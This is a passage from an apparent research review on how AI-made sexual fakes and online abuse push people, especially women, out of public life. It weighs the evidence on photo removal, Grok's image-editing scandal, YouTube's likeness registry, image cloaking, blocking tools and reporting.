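Both experiments measured intentions. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports actual behaviour in two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. If offensive comments keep people quiet, hiding those comments should bring some people back. In one trial, with about 100,000 users, a filter meant to hide all offensive comments reduced views of them by 12%. The researchers found no significant change in how much people posted, commented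 or visited. This is good evidence that a weak filter does little for the average user, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a strong filter or the effect on the few users who receive most of the abuse.

### Targets, bystanders and newcomers

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies looked at different people and different decisions.

Danish voters who read a threat against a minister can be disgusted and still feel safe. They may want to do something about it, which would fit the small rise in petition-signing. The minister, however, has to wonder whether the sender knows her address. A null result among voters is therefore no reason to doubt what targets say about themselves in surveys.

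We should also expect abuse to drive away more Wikipedia newcomers than state legislators, even if it hurts both equally, because newcomers lose nothing by leaving and legislators give up a career. Legislators can protect themselves in less drastic ways, such as dropping a subject or handing their accounts to an assistant, but a study of who runs again won't detect these.

A large effect on a small group can also barely change the average. Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 women would consider running for office, and seeing abuse deters ten of them. Abuse has then deterred a fifth of the potential candidates, but the share of all women who would consider running falls only from 5% to 4%. An experiment with about 670 people in each group, like the Danish one, would probably not detect that drop.

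Alizade, Ellger and colleagues (2026), in *Does political violence undermine descriptive representation?*, found signs of such a pattern in Germany. In 2,079 municipalities, the share of women on party lists did not fall after attacks on politicians in the year before a local election. In preregistered experiments with 3,590 people, some participants read that crimes against local politicians were rising. Women with a strong interest in politics remained as willing to run. Willingness may have fallen among women with little interest, but this evidence is weaker because only one of the three surveys included them. If the effect is real, abuse deters some women before they become candidates, so a study of candidates can't detect it.

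Total comments could also stay the same when a toxic discussion silences some people, because it may provoke others to write more. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) recruited 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. People who saw the discussion as toxic were more likely to write nothing, but among those who commented at least once, those who saw it as toxic wrote more. Anyone who joined such a discussion later would mostly read comments from people it had provoked.

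Oswald and colleagues didn't randomise toxicity, so this pattern may partly reflect the kind of person who notices it. They did randomise two attempts to widen participation. Two communities offered members $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment, and two others got reminders to stay civil along with Reddit's built-in spam filter. The payments spread participation more evenly, but the reminders had no detectable effect. There was little toxicity for the reminders to reduce, perhaps because participants knew researchers were observing them, as the Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* mentions. With only two communities in each condition, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest benefit.

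### The missing experiment on AI-made images

All of this evidence concerns abuse in general, most of it text. Only one experiment seems to have varied whether people saw an AI-made sexual image and then measured their willingness to participate. *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* reports a preregistered study in which 1,904 Americans saw a mock social media feed containing an explicit fake of an invented politician, a private image or a control image. The explicit fake lowered viewers' opinion of the politician and their intention to vote for them, and it hurt male politicians more than female ones. The study found no evidence that it reduced viewers' own political ambition.

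As in the Danish experiment, the participants were bystanders, and the politician was fictional. Other deepfake experiments measure only reputational damage. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), for instance, tested fake videos that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. No experiment appears to have measured whether people post or participate less because someone might make a sexual fake of them. The causal evidence on withdrawal therefore concerns older forms of abuse and people who watched it happen to others.

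Evidence about rude replies on Twitter may not carry over well to fake images. An insult shows what the sender thinks of the target, but a fake image can also change what other people think of her. In interviews with 15 women for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), the main fear was how fast a fake could spread and pass as credible evidence. Women could face blame even when people knew the content was fake. If a fake does lose a politician votes, she also has a practical reason to avoid one, in addition to the distress it causes. For both reasons, fakes probably affect their targets more than rude replies do, though nobody knows by how much.

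Researchers could study this without making a fake of anyone. Bondeli (2024) surveyed 4,582 US citizens and found that, on average, they overestimated politicians' risk of abuse and violence. Women, queer people and nonwhite people overestimated it most. Bondeli then gave a randomly chosen group more accurate figures. Learning that the risk was lower than they had thought made people slightly more willing to run for office.

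A similar experiment could randomly assign people to three groups. The first would learn how nudify tools work and how often people misuse them, the second would get the same facts plus official advice to post fewer photos, and the third would get nothing. Everyone could then choose whether to add a photo to a public profile. The difference between the first and third groups in how many people add one would show the effect of the information, and the difference between the first and second would show how much the advice adds.

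## Removing photos, opting out and protecting one's own images

Governments, schools and police already give the advice that such an experiment would test, though nobody seems to have measured its effects. The advice is one of several safeguards that people have to use before anyone attacks them. The others are likeness controls and cloaking, which alters a photo slightly so that AI tools edit it badly.

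### School photos

In the case behind the British advice, blackmailers copied photos from a secondary school's website, used AI to turn them into sexual images of the pupils, and threatened to spread the images unless the school paid. According to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Schools given advice on image safety to keep ahead of threat* (2026), police called in the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet. IWF analysts confirmed about 150 abuse images and added their digital fingerprints to a list that companies use to block copies.

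On 8 May 2026 the IWF and 12 other organisations, including the National Crime Agency and the Welsh Government, published advice for schools. The Guardian's *UK schools should remove pupils’ online photos as AI blackmail threat grows* (2026) presented it as a recommendation to take down identifiable pictures of children or consider not using any. The full text, the UK Online Harms Early Warning Working Group's *Protecting your setting's images from AI manipulation and abuse*, is less absolute. It advises schools to consider whether they need pictures of children at all and, if they do, to prefer shots from a distance or over the shoulder, leave out full names, lower the resolution, and share in closed groups where possible.

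England's Department for Education went less far. Its training course for school staff, *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), was last updated on 19 May 2026. The *Module 3 transcript* advises school leaders to "consider their approach" to public images and, where necessary, put them behind a password, for instance in a parent portal. An MP asked the department what assessment it had made of the risk and whether it planned statutory guidance. The reply of 2 June (UK Parliament, 2026) contained no assessment. It pointed to existing guidance and proposed stronger content on cyber security.

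The advice has a sensible basis, because blackmailers need photos of recognisable children and an institution that might pay, and a school website supplies both. A school can take its photo gallery offline in an afternoon, at almost no expense and without giving anyone personal data. Since one incident produced about 150 abuse images, even a small reduction in risk may be worth the effort.

Such blackmail still seems rare. The working group said incidents did not yet appear widespread, though it expected more. In March 2025, Our Safer Schools' *A Guide for Schools on Preventing and Responding to AI-Generated Image Exploitation* (2025) had already mentioned a small number of cases. According to Schools Week's *More schools fear blackmail over pupil images posted online*, the law firm Browne Jacobson, which advises more than 1,300 schools, was "absolutely inundated" with questions after the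 IWF's warning but had not yet needed to help a school that had received a threat.

#### When removing photos helps

How much removing photos protects a pupil depends on how hard the attacker looks. A nudify tool needs only one photo. Suppose a pupil has 100 public photos, and a stranger browsing the internet has a 1% chance of coming across each one. The stranger then has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If she removes 99, the chance falls to 1%. But a classmate who knows her name and searches for her might have a 90% chance of finding each photo. Removing 99 then lowers the classmate's chance of finding at least one only from near certainty to 90%.

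(The calculation treats each photo as a separate chance, which is generous to the advice, because a stranger who finds one photo in a gallery has usually found them all.)

The last photo may also be one that neither she nor the school controls, such as one in a local newspaper, on a sports club's page or on another pupil's phone. If one school removes its photos, a blackmailer may target another school instead, which would displace the harm rather than prevent it.

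Australian reports suggest that people close to the school cause many of the problems. Between January and March 2026, eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, received more than 100 reports about anonymous accounts targeting schools and their staff. Much of the material was on TikTok and Instagram and consisted of face swaps, fake dance videos and memes about teachers. The people running the accounts were often believed to be current or former students. Current students see their teachers every day and could take their own pictures.

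Yet almost all of the reports involved images from the schools' websites or social media accounts. This is some evidence for removing photos, since students apparently used whatever was easiest to get. A student who has to photograph a teacher secretly might not bother. eSafety concludes that posting fewer images, or none, can reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

eSafety also gives a legal reason for caution. It can order the removal of a sexual deepfake, but a humiliating fake dance video of a teacher may fall below the legal threshold for abuse of adults. In eSafety's *School photo posts vulnerable to emerging AI threat*, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, names this gap as one of the reasons to assess the risks before posting. The teacher's missing headshot is therefore partly a substitute for a legal power that the regulator doesn't have.

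#### What schools and pupils give up

Schools can take down a gallery quickly, but completing the British working group's full checklist takes longer. It includes training all staff, auditing pupils' images every term or twice a year, renewing consent forms regularly, and replacing photos of pupils who have left. Some schools have changed how they take pictures. A marketing officer at Cedars Upper School in Bedfordshire told Schools Week that the school tends to photograph younger pupils from behind or over the shoulder. School Jotter's *Should Schools Still Put Photographs of Pupils on Their Websites?* advertises another option, AI-generated pictures of fictional pupils that a school can buy for its website.

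The lost recognition is harder to measure. A girl who wins a race appears as a distant, unnamed figure or not at all. Claire Archibald of Browne Jacobson advised schools against a "sweeping removal of all imagery" and suggested they consider what each photo is for.

If schools leave the choice to families, their public pages could end up showing mostly boys, because many parents of girls might refuse consent. They have more reason to refuse, since girls are usually the main victims of image abuse, according to the IWF's hotline manager. Nobody appears to have checked whether this is happening. A rule for all pupils avoids the imbalance, but makes every pupil give up something to protect a few.

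### Police advice to withdraw

Police give adults similar advice, often after an attack has begun. Posetti and colleagues report that police made women feel responsible for steps such as taking leave from their careers. Lea Hellmueller, quoted in Newswav's *Online violence and deepfakes push women out of work, survey finds*, accuses law enforcement of "outsourcing the responsibility for protection to the survivors". According to Tech Times UK, which gives no percentage, some British women who reported abuse to platforms or police said they were told to change their own behaviour.

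Advice to lock or leave an account is sometimes reasonable. An officer who can't identify an anonymous attacker can still suggest it immediately, and someone receiving hundreds of threats may want to hear it. But leaving doesn't remove images that already exist. The woman in the Instagram case before the Oversight Board had closed her account, and the fake video of her stayed up. Withdrawing is also a much greater sacrifice for a journalist or politician than taking down a gallery is for a school, because being visible is part of the job.

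Precautionary advice can also lack an end point. The FBI's *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, a public warning from June 2023, told people to post with discretion, make profiles and friend lists private, and search often for their own and their children's details, but didn't say how much searching was enough. British police, by contrast, had warned "Jane", the hacking victim, against searching for her own pictures.

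### Grok and the photo setting

In December 2025 the social network X added a button that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) pointed out that users had no way to exclude their photos. They could only ask others, for example in their profile, not to edit them.

Use rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who runs both businesses, posted a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of the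 total were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached just over three million by including men and children and covering 11 days. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, and so estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

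Posetti and colleagues describe the three million images as "nudified", but the Center also counted images of people in underwear or swimwear. Neither estimate is a count of victims, because neither shows how many people had agreed to the picture. Even so, the scale was new. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) cites the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day. Five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 undressing images an hour, though that is a narrower category than the one used for Grok.

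#### Payment, then a block

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell significantly. But Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made pictures for people who didn't pay.

In theory, the police can trace a subscriber through payment details. The deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Nolan that people can easily give false details and that tracing them helps only after they have made the image. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that X had simply turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said that many of the accounts making explicit images of her already belonged to verified users. She criticised the change for "placing an undue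 burden on the victims to report to law enforcement".

X announced a stronger measure on 14 January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and California had opened an investigation. Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into bikinis or other revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also promised to switch the function off in places where such images are illegal. Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026) reports that the next day Malaysia's regulators found the measures incomplete.

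This block required nothing from the people in the photos. By 22 January Grok's account largely ignored requests to put people in bikinis, according to Conger and colleagues, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. A woman could discover a fake posted under her photo, but she had no way to see one made in private.

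#### What the setting covered

In March 2026 X quietly added a setting that it said would "block modifications by Grok". In *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos*, Weatherbed (2026) reports The Verge's test of the setting. It stopped subscribers from editing a photo by tagging Grok in a reply, which X had already stopped non-paying users from doing. Other ways of editing the same photo with Grok still worked, including one available to free accounts.

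The setting appeared only in the iPhone app and only during an upload, so a user had to turn it on again for every photo. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* credits X with not burying it, while Weatherbed found it hard to locate, behind a paintbrush symbol and then a flag. Because the setting didn't appear for photos already on X, a woman with 400 old photos there would have had to delete and re-upload them to get this partial protection.

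Unlike most likeness controls, the setting required no extra personal data. But the person who uploaded a photo controlled the setting, even when the photo showed someone else. If a football club posts a team picture, each player depends on whoever runs the club's account to use it. People who have never joined X can't use the setting, though their pictures may well be on the site.

### YouTube's face registry

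YouTube's likeness detection addresses that last problem by searching for a person's face in videos that other people upload. According to Social Media Today, YouTube offered it to a small group of creators in October 2025, then extended it to selected officials, journalists and political candidates in March 2026 and to other people at high risk of impersonation in April. In May YouTube opened it to all users over 18, and according to Android Authority there are effectively no strict requirements for who counts as a "creator".

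YouTube does not search for a person's face by default. To enrol, she needs a YouTube channel and has to submit a government identity document and a short video of her face. Verification can take up to five days. According to the terms on YouTube's help page, the company stores the face video, her legal name and a template of her face for up to three years after she last signs in, but deletes them if she turns the feature off. Information from the identity document also stays in her payments profile, where she can delete it. PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over* reports the same storage rules after the May expansion. She chooses separately whether to let YouTube use her face and voice templates to improve the detection system.

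One good reason to require proof of identity is that, without it, a stalker could enrol with someone else's face and receive a list of new videos in which that person might appear. But handing over such sensitive data is a greater burden for some people than for others. A celebrity whose face is already in thousands of videos gives up little by adding one more, while a woman who has hidden from a violent former partner may not want a company to hold her legal name and face together.

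After she enrols, YouTube scans each new upload once and lists possible matches, which can include real footage of her as well as fakes. Enrolment doesn't remove any of these videos, so she has to look through the list and request each removal separately. YouTube may refuse, for instance if it considers a video parody or satire. The help page describes a search for faces only, with audio planned for 2026, so it would miss a fake that copies only her voice.

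TechYes' *Youtube likeness detection ai deepfake expansion all adults* (2026) reports that YouTube has described the number of removal requests as "very small". Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that creators flagged relatively few videos. The low numbers could mean that harmful fakes are rare on YouTube, that people find most matches harmless, or that the system misses fakes. YouTube hasn't published the figures that would distinguish between these explanations, such as how many matches people reviewed and what share of their requests succeeded.

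The registry is best suited to public impersonation, such as the fake health adverts that used Karen Davila's face. It helps much less with sexual images, most of which are on other sites or in private chats. Nobody under 18 can enrol, so the pupils in the British blackmail case could not have used it. YouTube still scans children's faces when looking for enrolled adults, though it says it discards those scans immediately.

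### Image cloaking

Cloaking, which researchers usually call image immunisation, is meant to protect a photo wherever it is shared. It targets diffusion models, which many AI image editors use. Such a model converts the photo into a compact set of numbers, then builds a new picture by removing random noise in many small steps, guided by the user's written instruction.

A barely visible change to the photo may greatly alter those numbers. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) describes two early versions of this idea, developed by Salman and colleagues. One disrupts the conversion into numbers, so that the model starts from a misleading version of the photo. The other accounts for the whole editing process and looks for changes to the photo that will spoil the finished picture.

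The software finds these changes by trial and correction. If the original photo is *x* and the change is *δ*, the owner publishes *x* + *δ*. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. In the tests for *SPIN* (2026), the software started with no change and took 20 steps, each time adjusting values by 1 in the direction that most disrupted the editing model. It never moved a value more than 8 from the original, or about 3% of the scale.

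Raising the limit on how much a photo can be changed gives stronger protection but makes the change easier to see. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) reports this trade-off in a study with 20 paid online participants and finds a good balance at a limit of 10. The participants' responses can't show what a professional photographer or a school would accept. The paper also tries to reduce the work by computing one pattern that fits any photo, while earlier methods compute a new one for each photo.

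#### How well it has held up

Many early results overstate how well cloaking protects photos. Researchers compared an edit of the cloaked photo with an edit of the original, and counted a large difference as protection. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* criticises this measure because it ignores whether the edit still did what the user asked. For example, a nudify tool might turn the cloaked photo into a fake nude with different lighting and a different pose from the one it made from the original. This would count as protection, even though the woman in the picture would be no better off.

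Newer studies count cloaking as successful only if the edit fails to follow the instruction or comes out badly degraded. In *SPIN*, two AI models judged this for 500 images with six instructions each. That is a better test, but the images included landscapes, artworks and indoor scenes as well as people, so a high average score doesn't show how often cloaking would stop a nudify tool.

The bigger problem is that the owner must choose a cloak without knowing which tool an attacker will use. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) therefore assumes that the attacker can use any editing model, and tests whether a cloak computed for one model also works on others. The tests used 100 images and leading open-source models, whose inner workings anyone can study.

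Earlier cloaks have done poorly against commercial models, which are a harder test. *MIRAGE* (June 2026) found that earlier methods could spoil edits by the open model Flux running on the researchers' own computers, but failed to protect photos from companies' editing services. Those services still produced high-quality pictures, although some didn't follow the instruction. Even the method from *Towards Transferable Defense*, which was designed to work across models, failed against them.

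*MIRAGE* instead proposes making a company's own safety check reject the photo, which its subtitle calls "false moderation". If it works, this approach could protect people from mainstream services that have such checks, but the makers of a tool built to undress people have no reason to include one. It would also create false positives by design, because the same cloak could stop the woman herself from using the service to brighten her photo.

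The British working group nevertheless lists "immunisation" tools among the software that schools should consider, though it names no product and gives no success rate. A school might reasonably use them to cloak photos it was going to publish anyway, but the evidence isn't strong enough to justify publishing more faces.

A person has to cloak each of her photos before posting it. She can do this without giving up any data if the software runs on her own computer, but an online cloaking service would receive the original photo. Cloaking doesn't protect copies that others already have or pictures that other people take of her. A published photo also keeps the cloak it had when she posted it, which may not work against editing models released later.

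### Who should have to opt in

The effect of each of these safeguards depends largely on what happens by default to people who have never heard of it. Changing the default would change who has to do the work, though not always for the better.

| Safeguard | If the person does nothing | With the opposite default |
|---|---|---|
| School photos in the US | The school may publish them | The school would need permission first |
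| X's setting for Grok (March 2026) | Subscribers can tag Grok to edit her photo | Grok would edit it only if she had agreed |
| YouTube's registry | YouTube doesn't search for her face | YouTube would need a face template for everyone |
| Cloaking | Her photo goes online unchanged | Phone makers or platforms would cloak every photo |

The first row reflects FERPA, a US student privacy law. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake sextortion forces schools to remove student photos from websites* explains that schools may publish certain information about pupils, including photos, unless a guardian opts out. Schools have to notify guardians, but the notices may stop after a pupil leaves, so old photos can stay online long after the family has forgotten them. British schools commonly use consent forms instead. IWF's *Child sexual abuse material generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) advises explaining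 on those forms how people can misuse ordinary photos, and making clear that families can limit or withdraw consent.

The case for asking people first is strong when the default lets strangers alter their pictures. If, say, 5% of X's users found and used an opt-out setting, the other 95% would remain exposed to that kind of edit, including many who would object if they knew. An opt-in would protect them all, and people who enjoy having strangers edit their photos could still allow it. The main loss would be the company's, through fewer edits and perhaps less activity. X's head of product reported record engagement on the site in early January, though he didn't mention the images.

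Face searches are different because the default determines who has to hand over data. If YouTube enrolled everyone automatically, it would have to build a system that recognises everyone, including the people who most want to avoid it. Voluntary enrolment is better, even though most people who appear in a fake video will then have to find it themselves.

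## Blocking, muting and filtering by the target

Once abuse has started, a target's fastest response is to control what she sees. Most tools for this leave the abuse in place. This matters more for a fake image than for an insult in a private message, because a fake image does much of its damage when other people see it.

### What each tool does

Muting is the mildest tool. On the social network Bluesky, according to *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), muting an account removes its posts from the user's own feeds and notifications. Everyone else still sees them, and the muted person doesn't find out. Blocking hides each account's posts from the other and stops the two from replying to, mentioning or reposting each other, and the blocked person can usually tell.

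To mute words, the user lists them, and the platform hides text that contains them. A simple filter matches letters exactly, so the user must list each spelling of a slur separately. Automatic hiding uses a program that scores each message for abuse and hides those above a threshold. It can catch an insult that nobody listed, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

Users who limit replies decide in advance who may comment, for instance only their followers. With a shared blocklist, one person or group compiles a list of accounts, and every subscriber blocks them all. In *Online Harassment and Content Moderation*, Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues call this preemptive blocking because many subscribers will never have encountered the people on the list.

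A target can also have someone else read her messages first, pass on what she needs, and delete or save the rest. Squadbox, a 2018 tool cited in *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023), applied this idea to email harassment, with friends as moderators.

| Tool | What the target no longer sees | What everyone else still sees | What the abuser can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
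| Muting an account | Its posts and replies | All of them | Everything, without knowing about the mute |
| Blocking an account | Its posts, replies and messages | Its posts about her | Contact her from another account |
| Muting words | Text containing those words | Usually all of it | Change the spelling or send a picture |
| Limiting replies | Replies from outside the chosen group | Her post without those replies | Write about her elsewhere |
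| Shared blocklist | Posts from every listed account | Those same posts | Open an account that isn't on the list |
| Automatic hiding | Messages the program scores as abusive | Usually all of them | Reword a message until it gets through |
| Delegated inbox | Whatever the helper holds back | Anything the abuser posts publicly | Keep writing, and distress the helper |

The third column has exceptions. Some filters hide comments under a user's posts from her visitors as well as from her. Blocking can also limit a post's audience. In *Ignorance is not Bliss*, a study by Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025), one participant said he blocked people who quoted his posts mockingly so that their followers would not see the quoted post.

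### Content hidden only from the person who reported it

Some platforms apply this kind of personal filter when a target has asked for content to be removed. For *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett went through the steps for reporting an intimate image on seven platforms between February and May 2026. TikTok and X state that reported content will no longer appear in the reporter's own feed but will stay visible to others during the review. Meta, Snapchat, Google and Reddit don't explain what happens to it during that time.

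This is close to the reverse of what the target needs. Suppose a teacher reports a fake nude of herself. The image disappears from her feed, but her pupils can still see it while the platform reviews her report. She may even think it has been taken down, and to check she would have to use another account or ask someone else to look.

X and Reddit also offer to block the person who posted the image, and TikTok offers to mute them. But blocking someone can make it harder to report them. Harlan and colleagues cite the case of a woman who repeatedly blocked her abuser on Reddit and then found that the site wouldn't let her report him.

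### Keeping up with new accounts

Most people block few accounts. *User Blocking Considered Harmful?* (2018) covers 223,487 Twitter accounts whose owners had used a website that lists the accounts a person has blocked. The median account had blocked 15 others, but 3,770, about one in 60, had blocked more than 1,000. The data end in 2017, before generative AI, and people who look up their own block list probably block more than average.

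A block is also a poor sign that harassment has taken place. *Who's Blocking Whom?* (Galbiati, Bono and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.07 million blocks that 219,487 Bluesky users made in the summer of 2024. Only about 5% came within a week after a recorded interaction between the two accounts, such as a reply or a like. Including pairs who had both interacted with the same third account raised the share to about 22%. The data don't show who had read a post, so many people may have blocked someone after only reading what they wrote. A tool that suggested blocks from a user's recent direct interactions would therefore miss about 19 of every 20 blocks that people make.

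(Galbiati and colleagues could do this study only because Bluesky makes blocks public. They withheld the raw data because it reveals sensitive relationships, and a harasser could use the same public records to see who has blocked him.)

Blocking one account at a time fails when the abuser keeps opening new ones. Heung and colleagues interviewed 23 disabled social media users in North America and Europe, all of whom had blocked harassers. One described an Instagram account called "I hate wheelchairs" whose owner kept coming back, by then as "Ihatewheelchairs4". Another had blocked some of the accounts posting the same comment but couldn't keep up with the rest.

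AI can make blocking and muting more work for the target. If blocking an account takes five seconds, she can block ten abusive accounts in less than a minute. But if someone uses software to run 2,000 accounts that each send one message, blocking them all takes almost three hours, and she has to see every message first. A language model can also word each message differently, so that a list of muted words catches few of them.

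How well blocking works depends on how hard the platform makes it to open new accounts, which the target can't influence. None of the seven platforms that Harlan and colleagues examined outlined a way to deal with people who open new accounts to keep posting intimate images.

With a shared blocklist, one person can identify an abusive account and protect every subscriber from it, but a mistake also affects every subscriber. If a list with 10,000 subscribers wrongly includes a journalist, she loses 10,000 potential readers at once and may never learn why. Galbiati and colleagues warn of a similar problem with software that recommends blocks. The number of blocks an account has already received helps predict whether it will be blocked again, but a high number may reflect controversy or a coordinated campaign. Harassers could block a woman in large numbers to make the software recommend that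 strangers block her too.

Word filters also need upkeep. Most of the people Heung and colleagues interviewed had never used one, but one interviewee who did use them said she was constantly adding variations of the same phrase. She had also entered her own personal details, so that the filter would catch any attempt to publish them in her comments.

### Missed threats, contacts and evidence

A filter that hides insults from the target may also hide death threats. Some participants in the same study wanted to keep seeing hate for this reason. Google's experimental filter Tune came with a warning that it wasn't meant for direct targets of harassment, because seeing a threat can be vital to their safety.

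Blocking has a similar drawback when the abuse is about the target but addressed to others. One participant disliked not being able to see what a blocked harasser was saying about her. A woman who blocks an account that posts fake images of her won't see the next one, and most platforms will act only after someone reports it.

The target may also lose evidence she could show the police if a filter deletes messages instead of storing them. Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* recommends a design closer to an email spam folder, with a central place to review abuse, flags for particularly dangerous messages, and features for keeping records and sharing the work with helpers. A helper can spare her from reading the messages, but then has to read them instead, along with any private messages from friends or confidential sources.

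Blocking, muting and filtering also remove useful contact. In the study by Heung and colleagues, a participant who posted about chronic illness muted the word "herbal" to stop spam about miracle cures, and worried that she was also losing genuine comments about herbal tea. A reporter who accepts messages only from people she follows shuts out strangers with tips. The loss is greater for people who attract more abuse, as "Jessica" did in the texting experiment.

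Blocking can also provoke more abuse. Another participant said that some harassers post a screenshot of the block as a trophy, which may lead their followers to harass the target. Muting avoids this because the harasser doesn't know they have been muted.

Many of these losses would be smaller if targets could see what a filter had caught. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 activists in Germany three times about an imaginary filter for Instagram. All 40 had experienced hate speech and rated control over comments as important. For comments, short videos and private messages, the feature they ranked highest was being able to choose whether the filter deletes detected hate speech, blurs it, puts it behind a warning or moves it to a "review later" folder. The researchers had suggested this feature at the start, which may have helped its ranking, and nobody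 has tested whether the activists would keep up with such a folder. For private messages, the activists also wanted to filter images, which a list of muted words can't do.

### Experiments that hid toxic posts

Two field experiments tested the effects of using software to hide abusive text from ordinary users. In the first, *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group without notifying them. This filter was far stronger than the one in the Nextdoor trial. Over six weeks, it hid about 7% of what the group would have seen, and the average toxicity of the rest was 73% lower than in the control group.

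People with the filter spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a 9.2% fall) and 1.8 more minutes on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing. An overall index of activity, which included posts and reposts, also fell slightly, so there was no sign that a more civil feed made the average user more active. As with Nextdoor, the effect could be larger for the few people who receive most of the abuse, and an average would not show this.

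People whose feeds were filtered also wrote posts and comments that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, perhaps because they had fewer provocations to answer. A filter used only by targets can't have this effect on abusers, who still see everything. But platforms have a financial reason not to filter for everyone, because the filter reduced the number of adverts people saw on Facebook by 27%.

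In the second experiment, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and measured its effect on mental health. Surprisingly, symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations among people for whom it hid toxic posts. This was an average of 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and about one point on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

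Part of the control group had a similar share of posts hidden at random, and their symptoms didn't change, so losing toxic posts specifically was probably the cause. The researchers suggest that the filter also removed quarrels among people the users knew or sided with and left them feeling cut off. Loneliness did rise, and there was almost no effect on people who mainly used Reddit, where personal ties matter less. The main weakness is that the analysis covers only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropping out was unrelated to whether someone had the filter.

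These participants hadn't asked for a filter and weren't told what it did. It mostly hid posts from other people's arguments, and it left private messages alone. The results therefore don't show that targets should leave their filters off. Someone who turns on a filter after a hundred threats is in a different position. She might feel relief or worry about what she isn't seeing. One woman told Heung and colleagues that she would click to reveal a hidden comment about 80% of the time.

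Both extensions also analyzed only text, so neither experiment shows what hiding fake images would do. A fairer test would recruit people who are being harassed and want a filter, give it to a random half of them immediately and the rest two months later, and compare how much each group posts and how many serious threats each group misses.

### The case for leaving control with the target

Unlike platform enforcement, a block works within seconds, at any hour, and needs no ruling on whether something counts as abuse. A man who sends a woman ten polite messages a day may not be breaking any rule, but she can still block him. Luther and colleagues point out that targets often know which words and people are likely to cause harm, while automated systems struggle to judge this.

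Mistakes also do less harm. If a platform wrongly removes a post, everyone loses it, but if a woman wrongly blocks a critic, he can still speak to everyone else. This may partly explain why people preferred personal tools to platform moderation in a representative survey of 984 US adults that Luther and colleagues cite. The argument is weaker for shared blocklists, where one mistake can cut someone off from thousands of people.

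In *Better Online Living through Content Moderation*, King (2015) defends blocking and filters as a way for people, including some with post-traumatic stress, to decide what they can cope with. The people Heung and colleagues interviewed said much the same, and one called blocking "the best option for your own health". Stevens and colleagues found that women use such tools somewhat more than men do. This greater use therefore means extra work for women, but also some benefit to them.

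But several of the same participants objected that everyone else could still read the hate. One asked why a platform would delete other kinds of hate speech for all users and leave her to filter out hatred of disabled people.

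## Reporting and removal after the image is online

Blocking and filtering leave a fake image online, where other people can see it. To get it removed, the target usually has to report it to every site that hosts it. Two recent studies describe this process. Harlan and colleagues walked through the reporting steps on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. They show what a target has to read, choose and fill in, but acknowledge that their walkthrough doesn't show what it is like to do so in a crisis.

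For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 US adults who had tried to get intimate images of themselves removed. They recruited partly through a victim support group and social media accounts that survivors follow, and sought people with long experience of reporting, so the interviews can't show how often reporting goes badly. The cases they describe in detail involve real photos, but people who report fakes mostly have to use the same forms.

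### Finding copies and saving evidence

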